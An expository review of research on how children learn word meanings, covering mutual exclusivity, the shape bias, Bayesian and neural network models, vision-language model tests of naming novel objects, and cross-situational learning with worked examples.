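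In *Mutual exclusivity and phonological novelty constrain word learning at 16 months*, Mather and Plunkett (2011) found that infants could attach a novel word to a novel object, but that this depended on how new the word sounded.

Models based on competition have no explicit rule that each object has one name. They record which words occur with which objects, and the preference for one name follows from those records. In Regier's (2005) model, an object's first name interferes with memory for a second. A model by Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009) instead favours simple vocabularies, in which a word has a second meaning only if someone has used it that way.

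More experience should strengthen the effect. If a cup had two names, "cup" and "dax", and speakers used each half the time, the probability of hearing only "cup" on three occasions would be (1/2)³, or 1 in 8. After ten occasions it would be 1 in 1,024. The more often a child hears "cup" and nothing else, the less likely it is that the cup is also called "dax". A learner who reasons this way need not assume in advance that objects have only one name, but she must assume that speakers would have used a second name if there were one.

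Lewis and colleagues favour models of this kind because gradual growth is built into them and they predict that repeating the first name will strengthen the effect. The other accounts can accommodate growth only by adding an assumption, such as that older children recall names faster. *Children Value Informativity Over Logic in Word Learning* also reports that toddlers' choices in ambiguous situations matched predictions from learning theory.

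But competition alone does not explain why children's choices depend on whether Percy heard a fact, or on whether the speaker put focus on a word. Most plausibly, associations make the familiar object a weaker candidate, and by two or three years old children also use what they understand about speakers. The evidence for a separate constraint on vocabulary is weaker, because its distinctive prediction, that facts should not work like names, failed.

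### Choosing an object and learning its name

A child who hands over the tongs has worked out what the speaker wants, but she may not have learned that tongs are called "dax". Horst and Samuelson (2008) tested two-year-olds on both. Lewis and colleagues report that the children generally chose the novel object when they heard a novel word, but did poorly when the researchers asked for it by name five minutes later.

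McMurray, Horst and Samuelson (2012) built a model that explains how this can happen. The model distinguishes selecting a referent from learning a word, as Cacioli (2026) notes in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*. Selection is a quick competition between the objects in view. Learning slowly strengthens the associations between words and objects over many occasions.

In such a model, the child can easily choose the tongs even though she barely associates them with "dax", because the cup is already strongly linked to "cup". That one occasion strengthens the new association only a little. If she later has to find the dax among several objects she has no names for, she can no longer rule any of them out, and the weak association may not be enough.

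Two-year-olds sometimes remember a new word after hearing it once in an ambiguous situation, but not reliably. In *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds*, Spiegel and Halberda (2011) gave children one brief exposure to a new noun without making clear what it named, and the children still identified the right object on a later retention trial. An older experiment by Carey and Bartlett also found lasting memory, but the children had more help. An adult asked a child to fetch a tray, saying "Not the red one, the chromium one," so the child could tell that "chromium" was a colour word and which tray it described. The 80% in the standard test measures how often children choose the right object, not the share of new words they learn.

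### Children who hear several names for one thing

A child learning English and French hears both "dog" and "chien" for the same animal. If children learn from experience to expect one name per object, those who grow up with several languages should expect this less strongly. Byers-Heinlein and Werker (2009) compared infants of about 18 months who were learning one, two or three languages. *A Dog With Two Names?*, in The American Scholar, reports that those learning two languages showed a weaker preference for one name per object than those learning one. Those learning three showed no reliable preference.

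Later evidence is similar but less clear. For children learning more than one language, Lewis and colleagues found an effect of 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 1.28. This estimate comes from only 12 results, and the interval includes both no effect and an effect almost as large as in other children. After adjusting for age, the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The effect also grew with age in children learning several languages, so many of them may develop it later.

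Even a real difference would not show that these children have learned to expect two names. They may know each word less well because they divide their time between languages, and the experiment that varied how often children heard a name suggests that this alone would weaken the effect.

Whether children rule out a second name for an object can also depend on whether the speakers use the same language. Le and Barner describe a 1990 study by Au and Glusman in which one experimenter taught children a name for an object and another, who had been absent, asked for something by a different name. The children ruled out the named object when both experimenters spoke the same language, but chose at random when one spoke English and the other Spanish. This fits the idea that children consider which words a speaker would use, although they may simply disregard what they learned from one kind of speaker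 when they listen to another. Context also seems to matter, since Kalashnikova, Mattock and Monaghan report in *Flexible Use of Mutual Exclusivity* (2016) that children failed to accept two names for one object when they heard only audio recordings of the speakers.

Children learning one language also hear several names for the same thing. A parent may call the same animal "dog", "doggy" and "woof-woof". Casey and Lew-Williams (2026), in *English-hearing toddlers learn words from consistent and variable labels*, cite findings that the words children learn earliest are the ones they hear in the most variants. To test the effect of variants directly, they taught 58 toddlers aged 18 to 36 months names for novel objects. Some objects had a consistent name, such as "tanzer". Others also had variants, either like those in ordinary baby talk, such as "tan-tan" and "tanny", or unusual ones, such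 as "zer-zer" and "y-zer".

When the toddlers later heard the standard name, they looked at the right object 65% of the time if the name had been consistent, 60% if they had heard ordinary variants and 54% if they had heard unusual ones. Only the first two figures were reliably above the 50% expected by chance. The experiment shows that toddlers can learn a name while hearing other names for the same thing. The difference between ordinary and unusual variants was not reliable, so whether familiar kinds of variation are easier remains unclear.

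Variants of one name challenge mutual exclusivity less than two unrelated names would. "Tanny" sounds like "tanzer", and the researchers tested only the standard name, so the toddlers could have ignored the variants. The toddlers also saw one object at a time while learning, which left little doubt about what the speaker was naming. A default assumption that each object has one name would matter most when a child has to choose between objects, and the child could drop it when an adult clearly uses a second name for the same object.

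## How children and networks come to generalize names by shape

A child who has worked out which object a speaker means by "dax" still has to decide what else counts as a dax. Most of the nouns she hears refer to things of one kind, and things of one kind often have the same shape, so it is hard to tell whether children generalize names by kind or by shape.

### Same kind or same shape

Markman's taxonomic assumption is that children extend a new word to other things of the same kind. This is surprising because young children otherwise pay a lot of attention to which things go together. When asked to sort objects, they tend to put scissors with paper rather than with other tools.

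In 1984 Markman and Hutchinson tested whether hearing a name changes which things children group together. Cimpian and Markman describe the design in *The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning*. The experimenter showed preschool children something familiar, such as a cow, and offered them two options, such as a pig and some milk. Half the children heard a name for the cow in "puppet language", such as "dax", and had to find another dax, while the other half heard no name and had to find "another one". Children who had heard a name chose the pig more often.

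However, a pig also looks more like a cow than milk does, so the children might have been choosing by shape. In 1992, Baldwin separated the two possibilities by giving preschoolers a new word for a familiar object, such as a flower, and asking them to choose between a tree, which is also a plant, and a wheel, which has a similar outline. They chose the object with the similar shape 54% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so this is not much evidence that children prefer shape, but it is a problem for the taxonomic assumption, which predicts that they would prefer the tree.

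Imai, Gentner and Uchida found a clearer preference for shape in 1994. They named an item, such as a carrot, and offered three- and five-year-olds three others, such as a potato, a rabbit and a nail. The children chose the item with the same shape, in this case the nail, 62% of the time, when guessing would give 33%.

Cimpian and Markman argued in 2005 that the method produced these results. Preschoolers often don't realize that carrots and potatoes are both vegetables, so a child looking for another thing of the same kind may have thought none of the choices was right. In a similar task by Chouinard, 43% of participants were unwilling to choose any item, and many children searched the room for something better. If the experimenter insists on an answer, shape is the most obvious basis for choosing.

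The pictures also emphasized shape. They were line drawings without backgrounds, and a toothbrush could be drawn as big as an axe. Most of Imai's objects had very simple outlines, like a cookie and a coin, so a child could have thought that the new word meant "round".

In six experiments, Cimpian and Markman found that the preference for shape disappeared when the objects were more complex, when the pictures showed them in a natural setting, or when children did not have to choose. Children even preferred an object with a different shape if it belonged to the same basic-level category, such as "car". So when children recognize what kind of thing an object is, they extend its name to others of that kind. But these experiments used familiar objects, and children often have to learn names for things they have never seen before.

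### Names for unfamiliar objects

Landau, Smith and Jones tested this case in 1988, in the experiment that introduced the shape bias. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You’re A Dog* describes the procedure. A researcher showed a three-year-old a blue, U-shaped piece of wood about two inches across and said, "This is a dax." She then brought out seven other objects. Some had the same shape but differed in size or were made of cloth or sponge. Others matched the dax in size and texture but had a different shape. She held up one object and asked whether it was a dax, or held up two and asked which one was.

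In *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review the thirty years of research that followed the original study. They report that in that study, children of about two and older extended an object's name to others of the same shape, not to those of the same material or size. Children were less consistent when the researchers asked which objects were "alike" without using a name. The sample was too small by today's standards, but many later experiments have found the same effect.

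Kucker and colleagues interpret shape as a child's first guess about a new category, and report that children rely on it more for new categories than for well-known ones. This is easy to reconcile with Cimpian and Markman, who accept that shape is a useful clue to what kind of thing an object is but deny that "dax" simply means "dax-shaped thing" to a child. Experiments that give children another clue support this view. For example, when preschoolers see what an unfamiliar object does, they extend its name to other objects with the same function, even if those look different.

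The shape bias also depends on what kind of thing the object seems to be, much as children extend names for solid things and substances differently. English-speaking three-year-olds go by shape alone for an ordinary object, but if it has eyes or other signs of being an animal, they want the texture to match too. English-speaking two-year-olds go by shape in both cases, while Japanese-speaking two-year-olds already look for a match in both shape and texture when an object has eyes. Japanese uses different verbs for the presence of animate things ("iru") and inanimate things ("aru"), so these children constantly hear a distinction that English grammar does not mark in this way.

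Such differences suggest that children learn at least part of the shape bias, and so does its timing. The bias appears only after children stop relying mainly on parts to recognize things, and the number of words a child says predicts it better than the child's age does. Children who talk late do not show the same bias as other children. But these are correlations, so attention to shape might help children learn words, learning words might teach them to attend to shape, or both might depend on something else.

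### Teaching toddlers to attend to shape

Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, tested the direction of cause by teaching the bias to children who did not have it yet. They proposed four steps:

1. The child learns names for particular objects, such as this ball and that cup.
2. She notices what the objects with one name have in common, for example that balls are round.
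3. She notices that this holds across names, because things with the same name generally have the same shape.
4. She applies this to new names, and so learns them faster.

A toddler's ordinary vocabulary could support step 3, because most of children's first 300 nouns name categories with a characteristic shape.

Eight children aged 17 months came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and learned four invented names, "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". Each name applied to two objects with the same shape but different colours, textures and sizes. The experimenter played with each pair for five minutes, naming each object at least ten times. Halfway through, she brought out an object with a different shape and said that it was not a wif. Eight other children received no training.

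In the eighth week, the experimenter held up one of the training objects, named it and asked for another. The child chose among three new objects, one matching in shape, one in colour and one in texture. Trained children chose the shape match 88% of the time and untrained children 36%, when guessing would give 33%. The ninth-week test used new names for objects the children had never seen. Untrained children chose the shape match 34% of the time and trained children 70%, so the trained children had learned something about names in general, beyond the ones they were taught.

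Parents also filled in checklists of the words their children said at home. Over the eight weeks, trained children added an average of 41 object names, and untrained children added 14. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

Parents who brought their children in every week might have started naming more things at home. So Smith and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which they gave 24 new children a similar number of sessions but varied what the children learned.

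| Training | Test with the trained categories | Shape choices for new names and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Four names, each for objects of one shape | 66% chose by shape | 65% |
| The same objects without names | 62% chose by shape | 32% |
| Two names for objects of one colour, two for objects of one texture | 67% chose by the trained property | 34% |

All three groups learned how the training categories worked, but only the children who had heard names for objects of the same shape extended new names by shape. These children also learned object names faster at home. By the fifth week they said more object names than the children trained on colour and texture, and by the seventh week they said more than the children who had played with the objects without hearing names.

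This is strong causal evidence because the researchers assigned children to groups at random and the benefit was limited to object names. However, each group had only eight children, and the vocabulary counts relied on parents' reports. Kucker and colleagues cite two other studies in which teaching children the bias early also sped up their vocabulary growth. Objects in each training category matched perfectly in shape and in nothing else. Real categories are less clear-cut, so children may take longer to learn the bias from ordinary speech.

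Smith and colleagues conclude that word learning may not need built-in constraints of the kind Markman proposed. The experiment supports this for the shape bias, but the children may already have assumed that "wif" named the whole object. The four steps may also require the child to already perceive shape as a separate property. Smith and colleagues leave this open because earlier simulations had shown that a learner can come to separate one property from another by learning categories.

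### Learning about categories in general

Step 3 is an example of learning an overhypothesis, a belief about categories in general that limits which hypotheses a learner considers about a new one. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) showed how a learner can acquire one in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*. A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises them as evidence arrives. A hierarchical Bayesian model does this at several levels at once, so it can learn about wifs and about names in general from the same examples.

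Suppose, for example, that a learner has several bags of marbles and knows that each marble is black or white. She thinks it equally likely that every bag holds only one colour, with black and white bags equally common, or that every bag is an even mixture. She takes four marbles from one bag, and all are black. The chance of this is 1/2 if bags hold one colour, but (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 if they are mixed, so the evidence favours single-colour bags by 8 to 1. She then takes four white marbles from a second bag, which raises the odds to 64 to 1.

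Now she takes one black marble from a third bag. The probability that the next marble from this bag is also black is:

(64/65 × 1) + (1/65 × 1/2) ≈ 0.99

If she had never seen the other two bags, the probability would be (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 0.75. She learned almost everything she knows about the third bag from the other two. She could not have learned this by drawing one marble from each of a hundred bags, because a single marble is equally likely to be black under either hypothesis, so she needs at least two from the same bag.

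The same reasoning applies to names in place of bags. Smith's toddlers saw two objects for each of four names, and the two always had the same shape but different colours. If objects with the same name could have any of four equally common shapes, a pair would match by chance one time in four. Four matching pairs would therefore favour the rule that objects with the same name share a shape by 4⁴ = 256 to 1. The different colours rule out the same rule for colour. A learner who already perceives shape and colour and considers both rules can therefore learn the shape rule from eight objects.

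Kemp's models are more flexible than this example, because they can learn how uniform categories tend to be instead of choosing between two extremes. They can also learn to group categories into broader kinds, and so learn that shape matters for objects and material for substances. Kemp and colleagues hold that some overhypotheses must be innate, but that models like theirs can explain how people acquire the rest.

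### How few examples a network needs

Neural networks can acquire the same bias without using explicit rules or assigning probabilities to them. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018) describes an earlier network by Colunga and Smith (2005) that learned by strengthening the connections between units that were active together. It learned to generalize names by shape for solid things and by material for non-solid ones. Its training set contained 100 examples of each of ten categories, encoded in a highly simplified form.

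Feinman and Lake tested how few examples a network needs to learn to generalize names by shape. In their first experiment, each object was a string of 60 ones and zeros, with 20 digits each for shape, colour and texture. A small network learned to name objects by shape alone. The researchers then repeated Smith's test with new names, presenting the network with an unfamiliar object and three possible matches. They counted as its choice the match that produced the pattern of activity most similar to the first object's in the hidden layer, which lies between input and output.

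Before training, the network chose shape 35% of the time, colour 33% and texture 32%, as expected when nothing distinguishes the three sets of digits. After training on three examples of each of four names, it chose shape 80% of the time. Smith's toddlers had reached 70% with two examples of each of four names.

The network trained on only twelve objects, but it saw each one 200 times, for a total of 2,400 presentations. The toddlers heard at least 560 namings over seven weeks, on top of 17 months of other experience. The network also depended on a penalty for large weights, which Feinman and Lake found critical when there were few examples. This penalty is an inductive bias towards simpler solutions, but it does not favour shape over colour. It probably helped by shrinking the weights on colour and texture, which did not predict names.

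Children have to extract shape from what they see. Feinman and Lake's second experiment therefore used pictures of coloured polygons and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. This network needed more examples, but six pictures for each of eight names were enough for it to choose shape 75% of the time.

The same network could learn a colour bias just as well. When names depended on colour, it chose colour 73% of the time after only three examples of each of two names. Colour is easier to learn because a single pixel can reveal it, while recognizing a shape requires combining many pixels. Hill and colleagues found a similar imbalance in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), in which a simulated agent learned words by following instructions in a virtual world. When they taught it equal numbers of shape and colour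 words, it preferred colour. It showed a clear shape bias only after they taught it 20 shape words and no colour words. For networks like these, the shape bias depends on a vocabulary in which shape matters most.

Feinman and Lake also compared the timing of the bias with the growth of vocabulary. Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith had followed eight children and found that those whose attention to shape increased most also learned the most count nouns (r = 0.81). Across 20 networks that learned names for shapes, colours and textures together, the correlation was 0.76. This similarity is limited evidence that the bias itself speeds up learning, because a network uses the same internal features to name familiar shapes and to match new ones, so the two abilities should improve together. Smith's experiment with toddlers is much better evidence.

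If children learn the shape bias from their vocabulary, that still doesn't explain why languages have so many names based on shape. In *The emergence of the shape bias results from communicative efficiency*, Portelance and colleagues (2021) propose that the bias arises from the need to communicate efficiently. If they are right, children learn it from a language that earlier speakers adapted to make communication easier. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *Would you still call this Dax?* as evidence that models can adopt a shape bias spontaneously.

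### From texture to shape

Research on larger image networks at first seemed contradictory. Ritter and colleagues, in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), applied the children's test to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in about 1,000 categories. Feinman and Lake report that one of these networks chose shape 68% of the time. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet favoured texture, while people favoured shape. A network that favours texture might label a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

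Both results can be true because Ritter's test offered a choice only between shape and colour. A network can prefer shape to colour and still prefer texture to shape.

The texture preference no longer describes image models in general. Tür and colleagues cite later work showing that it depends on a model's architecture and training, and also on the language input in vision-language models, which take pictures and text and produce text. Gavrikov and colleagues found in 2025 that modern vision-language models are more biased towards shape.

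### Names for objects that do not exist

In June 2026, Tür and colleagues published a test of how such models extend a new name. They used an image generator to make pictures of 90 things. Thirty were familiar, such as a chair. Thirty were combinations, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster or a lion covered in feathers. The other thirty were invented and meant to resemble nothing real. They gave each thing a made-up name, such as "blomwich" for the chair.

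The researchers then altered each picture in 11 ways, in up to 20 steps of increasing strength, for a total of 19,176 images. Some changes, such as shifting the object's colour, replacing the background or giving the object a slimy texture, left its structure alone. Others deformed its shape, added parts or removed them.

The researchers tested five models: Qwen-2 VL, Idefics-3, Molmo-2, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini-2.5 Flash. In one test, a model saw the original picture with its new name among four other captioned pictures, then completed a caption for an altered version. All five models used the new name least for familiar things and most for the invented ones. For the three models with public weights, the researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the new name and found a broadly similar pattern.

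The test most like the children's showed the model only the original picture and the altered one. The model rated from 1 to 7 how strongly it agreed that both could have the new name. Thirty adults did the same for 800 pairs, with three people judging each pair.

People and models were sensitive to the same changes. Adding or removing parts lowered their ratings most, followed by deforming the shape and redrawing the picture in a cruder style. Changing the colour or background mattered much less, although Molmo-2 was more sensitive to colour than the other models. Across 56 combinations of type and strength of change, the correlation between average human and model ratings ranged from 0.74 for Idefics-3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o Mini.

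This does not measure how much more shape matters than texture, because the changes were not equally large. The texture edits blended gradually towards one new surface over 20 steps, while for the shape edits the researchers asked the image generator to boldly deform the previous image at every step. The comparison between people and models is fairer, since both saw the same pictures. But when the researchers checked 100 of the more complex edits by hand, they found 18 faulty ones, such as a picture that should only have lost a part but also gained one.

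A high correlation also does not mean that models and people would accept the same objects, because a model can rank the changes correctly and still rate all the changed objects too high. Tür and colleagues found that by the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, the average human rating had fallen below 3 ("somewhat disagree"), while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

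By the last step, people also rated altered invented things about two points lower than altered familiar ones, while the models' ratings hardly differed. Tür and colleagues suggest that people think a familiar kind has an underlying nature that survives a change in appearance. A badly deformed rabbit is still a rabbit, but someone who has seen only one example of an invented object has little besides its appearance to judge by. Similarly, children rely on shape most when they do not know what kind of thing they are looking at.

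The models may appear to extend names too widely partly because they tend to agree with whatever they read. When Qwen-2 VL was asked whether two completely different objects could have the same name, it answered 6, meaning "agree", for 30% of 1,000 pairs. Ratings are also not always a good guide to how a model will use a word. GPT-4o Mini's ratings were only loosely related to how often it used the new name in captions (a correlation of 0.29). By late 2026, all five models were well behind the strongest ones, which may extend new names differently.

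The study also cannot show how the models became sensitive to shape. Tür and colleagues had planned to track such biases while a vision-language model was training, but they found no clear pattern in how the biases developed, even for colour and texture.

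## Learning words by tracking what is present when they are heard

Markman's assumptions and the shape bias help a child guess a word's meaning the first time she hears it. In cross-situational learning, she compares the many occasions on which she hears the word. This is the main alternative to the view that children need strong biases about words. Its supporters think children can learn words mostly through a general ability to notice what occurs together.

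### A worked example

Suppose a child hears three new words across three scenes. In each scene an adult says two of the words, and nothing indicates which word names which object.

1. The adult says "tep" and "lorn" in front of a ball and a cup.
2. The adult says "tep" and "fim" in front of a ball and a shoe.
3. The adult says "lorn" and "fim" in front of a cup and a shoe.

The child counts how often each word has occurred with each object. Each cell below gives the counts after the first, second and third scenes.

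| Word | Ball | Cup | Shoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tep" | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| "lorn" | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| "fim" | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |

After the first scene, "tep" and "lorn" could each mean the ball or the cup. The second scene settles that "tep" means the ball, since it has now occurred twice with the ball and only once with any other object. "Lorn" and "fim" each remain tied between two objects until the third scene.

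A child who also assumed that each object has only one name, an assumption called mutual exclusivity, would learn all three words one scene sooner. Once she had matched "tep" to the ball, she could rule out the ball for the other two words, which leaves the cup for "lorn" and the shoe for "fim". She could still learn the words from cross-situational evidence without this assumption.

A child who keeps counts can also recover from some misleading evidence. Speakers often talk about things that are out of sight (Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2009). Suppose the adult says "tep" while looking for the ball in a room that contains only the cup. If the child had ruled out every object that was ever absent when she heard "tep", she would have no candidates left. With counts, the ball and the cup would be tied at two, and hearing "tep" again with the ball present could break the tie.

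### How words compete for an object

Simple counting links a word equally to every object in view, even an object that another word in the same utterance already accounts for. Yu and Ballard (2007) avoided this by borrowing a machine translation algorithm that learns a bilingual word list from pairs of sentences, without data on which words correspond. In their use of it, the scene replaces the second sentence. *A Probabilistic Computational Model of Cross-situational Word Learning* (Fazly, Alishahi and Stevenson, 2010) adapts the algorithm to process one utterance at a time, as a child must.

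Their model keeps a set of probabilities for each word, where p(m | w) is the probability that word w has meaning m. When an utterance arrives, each object in the scene has one unit of credit, which the model divides among the words in the utterance:

share of m that goes to w = p(m | w) / (sum of p(m | w′) over every word w′ in the utterance)

The model adds each share to a running total for that word and object. It then divides each of a word's totals by their sum to get the word's new probabilities.

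The three scenes show what this competition does. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example gives each word the learner has never heard a starting probability of 1/3 for each object and leaves out some small corrections. In the first scene, "tep" and "lorn" start with equal probabilities, so each gets half the credit for the ball and half for the cup. Both words now have a probability of 0.5 for the ball, 0.5 for the cup and 0 for the shoe.

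In the second scene, "tep" competes with "fim", which is new.

| Object | p(object given "tep") | p(object given "fim") | Share for "tep" | Share for "fim" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Shoe | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

The totals for "fim" are 0.4 for the ball and 1 for the shoe, which gives probabilities of 0.29 and 0.71. Simple counting left the two tied. The competition makes the shoe more likely because "tep" is already associated with the ball, although the model has no rule against giving an object a second name.

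Later evidence can override this preference. If someone later says only "fim" while only the ball is in view, "fim" has no competitor and gets all the credit for the ball. The preference is much stronger with the settings that Fazly and colleagues used, because their new words start with a probability of 1/8,500 for each meaning. With those settings, "fim" would get less than a thousandth of the credit for the ball in the second scene.

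This is also narrower than Markman's assumption, because words compete only within an utterance. After the second scene, "lorn" is still linked equally to the ball and the cup, even though "tep" is now linked more strongly to the ball. A child who expected each object to have only one name across her whole vocabulary would already have concluded that "lorn" means the cup.

In the standard test of mutual exclusivity, the model receives only the word "dax", along with a ball and an unfamiliar object. No other word competes with "dax", so its probabilities favour neither object. Fazly and colleagues therefore use the model to calculate a different probability, which is how likely someone naming each object would be to use the word "dax".

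p(w | m) = p(m | w) p(w) / (sum of p(m | w′) p(w′) over every word w′ in the vocabulary)

Here p(w) is how often the word w occurs. A ball is strongly linked to the word "ball", which makes the denominator large and the probability for "dax" small. After training on 1,000 utterances, the model gave "dax" a probability of 0.12 for the ball and 0.99 for the unfamiliar object.

Fazly and colleagues conclude that a child could pass the standard test without a special bias towards one name per object. Their model supports this, but it still has an inductive bias, because they chose to make words share credit for an object and to read the probabilities this way at the test. In *Calculating Probabilities Simplifies Word Learning*, Nematzadeh, Beekhuizen and colleagues compared several ways of calculating such probabilities and found that each introduces its own form of competition or mutual exclusivity.

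The model may also explain why two-year-olds in Horst and Samuelson's study chose the right object for a new word but did poorly when tested on it later. After one exposure to "dax" and one to another new word, the model gave "dax" a probability of 0.99 for the correct object and 0.47 for the other new object. But Horst and Samuelson's test also included a third object that the children had never seen. When Fazly and colleagues added such an object, the model gave "dax" a probability of 0.99 for it too, because no other word was associated with it.

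To test the model on realistic speech, they used recordings of adults talking to 12 children aged between 20 months and three years. They paired each utterance with the meanings of its own words and those of the next utterance, which added 78% more meanings on average. In a fifth of the pairs, they left out the meaning of one word. They counted a word as learned when its correct meaning had a probability above 0.7. After 20,000 utterances, the model had learned about 70% of the words, compared with about 90% without the extra meanings.

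The model needed fewer exposures to learn words introduced later, because it had already learned more of the words around them. This shows that word learning can speed up without a new learning mechanism or new biases, which some psychologists have proposed to explain the speedup in children.

### What adults and infants learn from ambiguous scenes

Yu and Smith (2007), in *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics*, tested whether people can learn this way. Students saw several pictures of uncommon objects at once and heard an invented name for each, in an order unrelated to the pictures' positions. After about five minutes of this, they heard one word at a time and chose which of four pictures it named. Guessing would get about a quarter of the words right. The first experiment had 38 students and the second had 28.

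| Experiment | Words and pictures per trial | Words to learn | Exposures per word | Words correct at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 18 | 6 | More than 16 |
| First | 3 | 18 | 6 | More than 13 |
| First | 4 | 18 | 6 | Almost 10 |
| Second | 4 | 9 | 8 | 5.1 |
| Second | 4 | 9 | 12 | 5.5 |
| Second | 4 | 18 | 6 | 9.5 |

Students did worse when each trial contained more words and pictures. Surprisingly, halving the number of words and doubling the exposures hardly changed the proportion they learned. Yu and Smith explain that in a smaller set, a word appears more often with the same wrong picture.

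Before the test, many students were sure they had learned nothing. Almost all of them reported looking for one word per object, although nobody had told them to. The experiment therefore shows that adults can combine evidence from ambiguous scenes, but not that they can do so without assuming mutual exclusivity.

*Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics* (Smith and Yu, 2008) adapted the task for 28 infants aged 12 months and 27 aged 14 months. The infants saw 30 slides, each showing two brightly coloured shapes, and heard two words per slide, such as "bosa" and "manu". There were six words, and each occurred ten times with its shape. The training took less than four minutes. In the test, the infants heard one word four times while they saw its shape and one of the others.

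Both age groups looked longer at the correct shape, and 46 of the 55 infants did so on average. Each group showed a reliable preference for four of the six words. These infants were younger than those who passed Halberda's test of mutual exclusivity at 17 months, so they are less likely to have relied on mutual exclusivity. But it can't be ruled out, because Pomiechowska's 12-month-olds could rule out a familiar object with the help of pointing.

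### One guess at a time

A learner could get these results without keeping counts, by guessing one meaning for a word, remembering only that guess, and checking it the next time she hears the word. If the guessed object is there again, she keeps the guess. Otherwise she makes a new one. Trueswell and colleagues call this strategy "propose but verify".

It can work well because the right object is always present in these experiments, so a correct guess never fails. Consider Yu and Smith's task with 18 words and four pictures per trial. The first guess is wrong with probability 3/4. On each later trial, the wrongly chosen picture is absent with probability 14/17, and a new guess is then right with probability 1/4. After six exposures, the probability that the learner has the right picture is:

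1 − 3/4 × (1 − 14/17 × 1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.76

This figure assumes perfect memory, but it is well above the students' score of about 53%. One therefore cannot tell from their final scores whether they kept counts or made single guesses.

The two strategies can lead to different choices after a wrong guess. Suppose the child in the worked example guesses in the first scene that "tep" means the cup. In the second scene she sees a ball and a shoe. If she kept counts, she should choose the ball, which was also in the first scene, but if she remembered only her guess, she has no reason to prefer either object.

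*Propose but verify* (Trueswell, Medina and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 15 students. On each trial the students saw five pictures, heard a sentence such as "Oh look, a zud!" and clicked on the object they thought the word named. Each of the 12 words occurred on five trials, each time with a new picture of the kind of object it named. No other kind of object appeared with the same word more than twice.

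The students improved over the five trials. But after a wrong choice, their next choice for that word was right only about 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, even though the correct object had been in view both times. Their eye movements also showed no sign that they remembered that object. In two further experiments, some trials showed only two pictures, so a student who chose wrongly had only one alternative to remember. Trueswell and colleagues again concluded that people do not keep several possible meanings of a word in memory. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022), success on a trial depended only on the previous trial for the same word.

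Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011), in *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, had found something similar with real scenes. They showed adults 40-second videos of parents talking to infants, with the sound off and a beep where the parent had said a particular word. There were 288 videos covering 48 common words. At least half the viewers guessed the word correctly in only 7% of the videos, and fewer than a third did in 90% of the videos.

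In a second experiment, an invented word replaced the beep, and viewers saw five videos for each word. One group saw only uninformative videos and did not improve. The other groups saw one informative video and four uninformative ones, in different orders. When the informative video came first, 37% of the final answers were right, compared with 9% when it came third and 10% when it came last. This effect of order suggests that viewers did not simply add up the evidence. Early wrong guesses seem to have interfered with later learning, because viewers did better on a late informative video if they had a break of one to three days before it.

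These results are strong evidence against a learner who records everything and compares it at the end, but weaker evidence against models such as Fazly's, where order also matters because early associations affect how credit is divided in later scenes. Trueswell and colleagues acknowledge that a viewer may not notice what the child in the video noticed. Most of the evidence also comes from adults who had to give an answer after every scene, although Medina and colleagues report that this requirement made no difference in a separate check.

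Wang, Luo and Li report in *Four‐ and six‐year‐old children track a single meaning* that children of these ages keep one meaning in mind when the referent is clear. Smith and Yu accept that either hypothesis testing or association could explain the results of their infant experiment.

### Attempts to combine the accounts

People may change strategy with the difficulty of the task. K. Smith, A. Smith and Blythe (2011), in *Cross-Situational Learning*, found that adults strictly eliminated candidate meanings when there were few. With more candidates, or when trials for different words alternated, adults used something closer to rough counting. The researchers place both strategies on one continuum and suggest that a single associative mechanism could produce them. Trueswell and colleagues object that Smith and colleagues never compared their models with a single-guess model.

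Yurovsky and Frank (2014) argue, based on two large experiments, that neither account is sufficient and that learning has elements of both. In their model, limits on attention and memory affect how well a learner tracks which words and objects occur together. Such a learner can remember her favoured guess well and the alternatives poorly. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, because Trueswell's students could have remembered the alternatives too weakly to affect their choices among five pictures.

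The dispute matters for inductive biases because a single-guess learner depends heavily on her first guess. Medina and colleagues accept that their account requires strong restrictions on the meanings a learner considers. A learner who keeps counts can recover from a misleading first exposure, but she also needs a short list of candidates because nobody could keep a count for every part, property and action in a room.

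### Adding the speaker's intention

The models so far link words directly to whatever is present. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum put a step in between: a speaker decides which objects to talk about, then chooses words for them. Their Bayesian model works out the speaker's intentions and the vocabulary together. It scores a possible lexicon, meaning a list of words and the objects they name, as follows:

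P(lexicon | situations) ∝ P(lexicon) × ∏ Σ P(words | intention, lexicon) × P(intention | objects)

The sum covers everything the speaker might have intended in a situation, and the product covers all the situations. P(lexicon) is higher for lexicons with fewer entries. The speaker may have intended none of the objects in view, so a remark about an absent ball, heard when a cup is present, need not count as evidence that "ball" means cup. Words such as "the" can also stay out of the lexicon if their use doesn't depend on any particular object.

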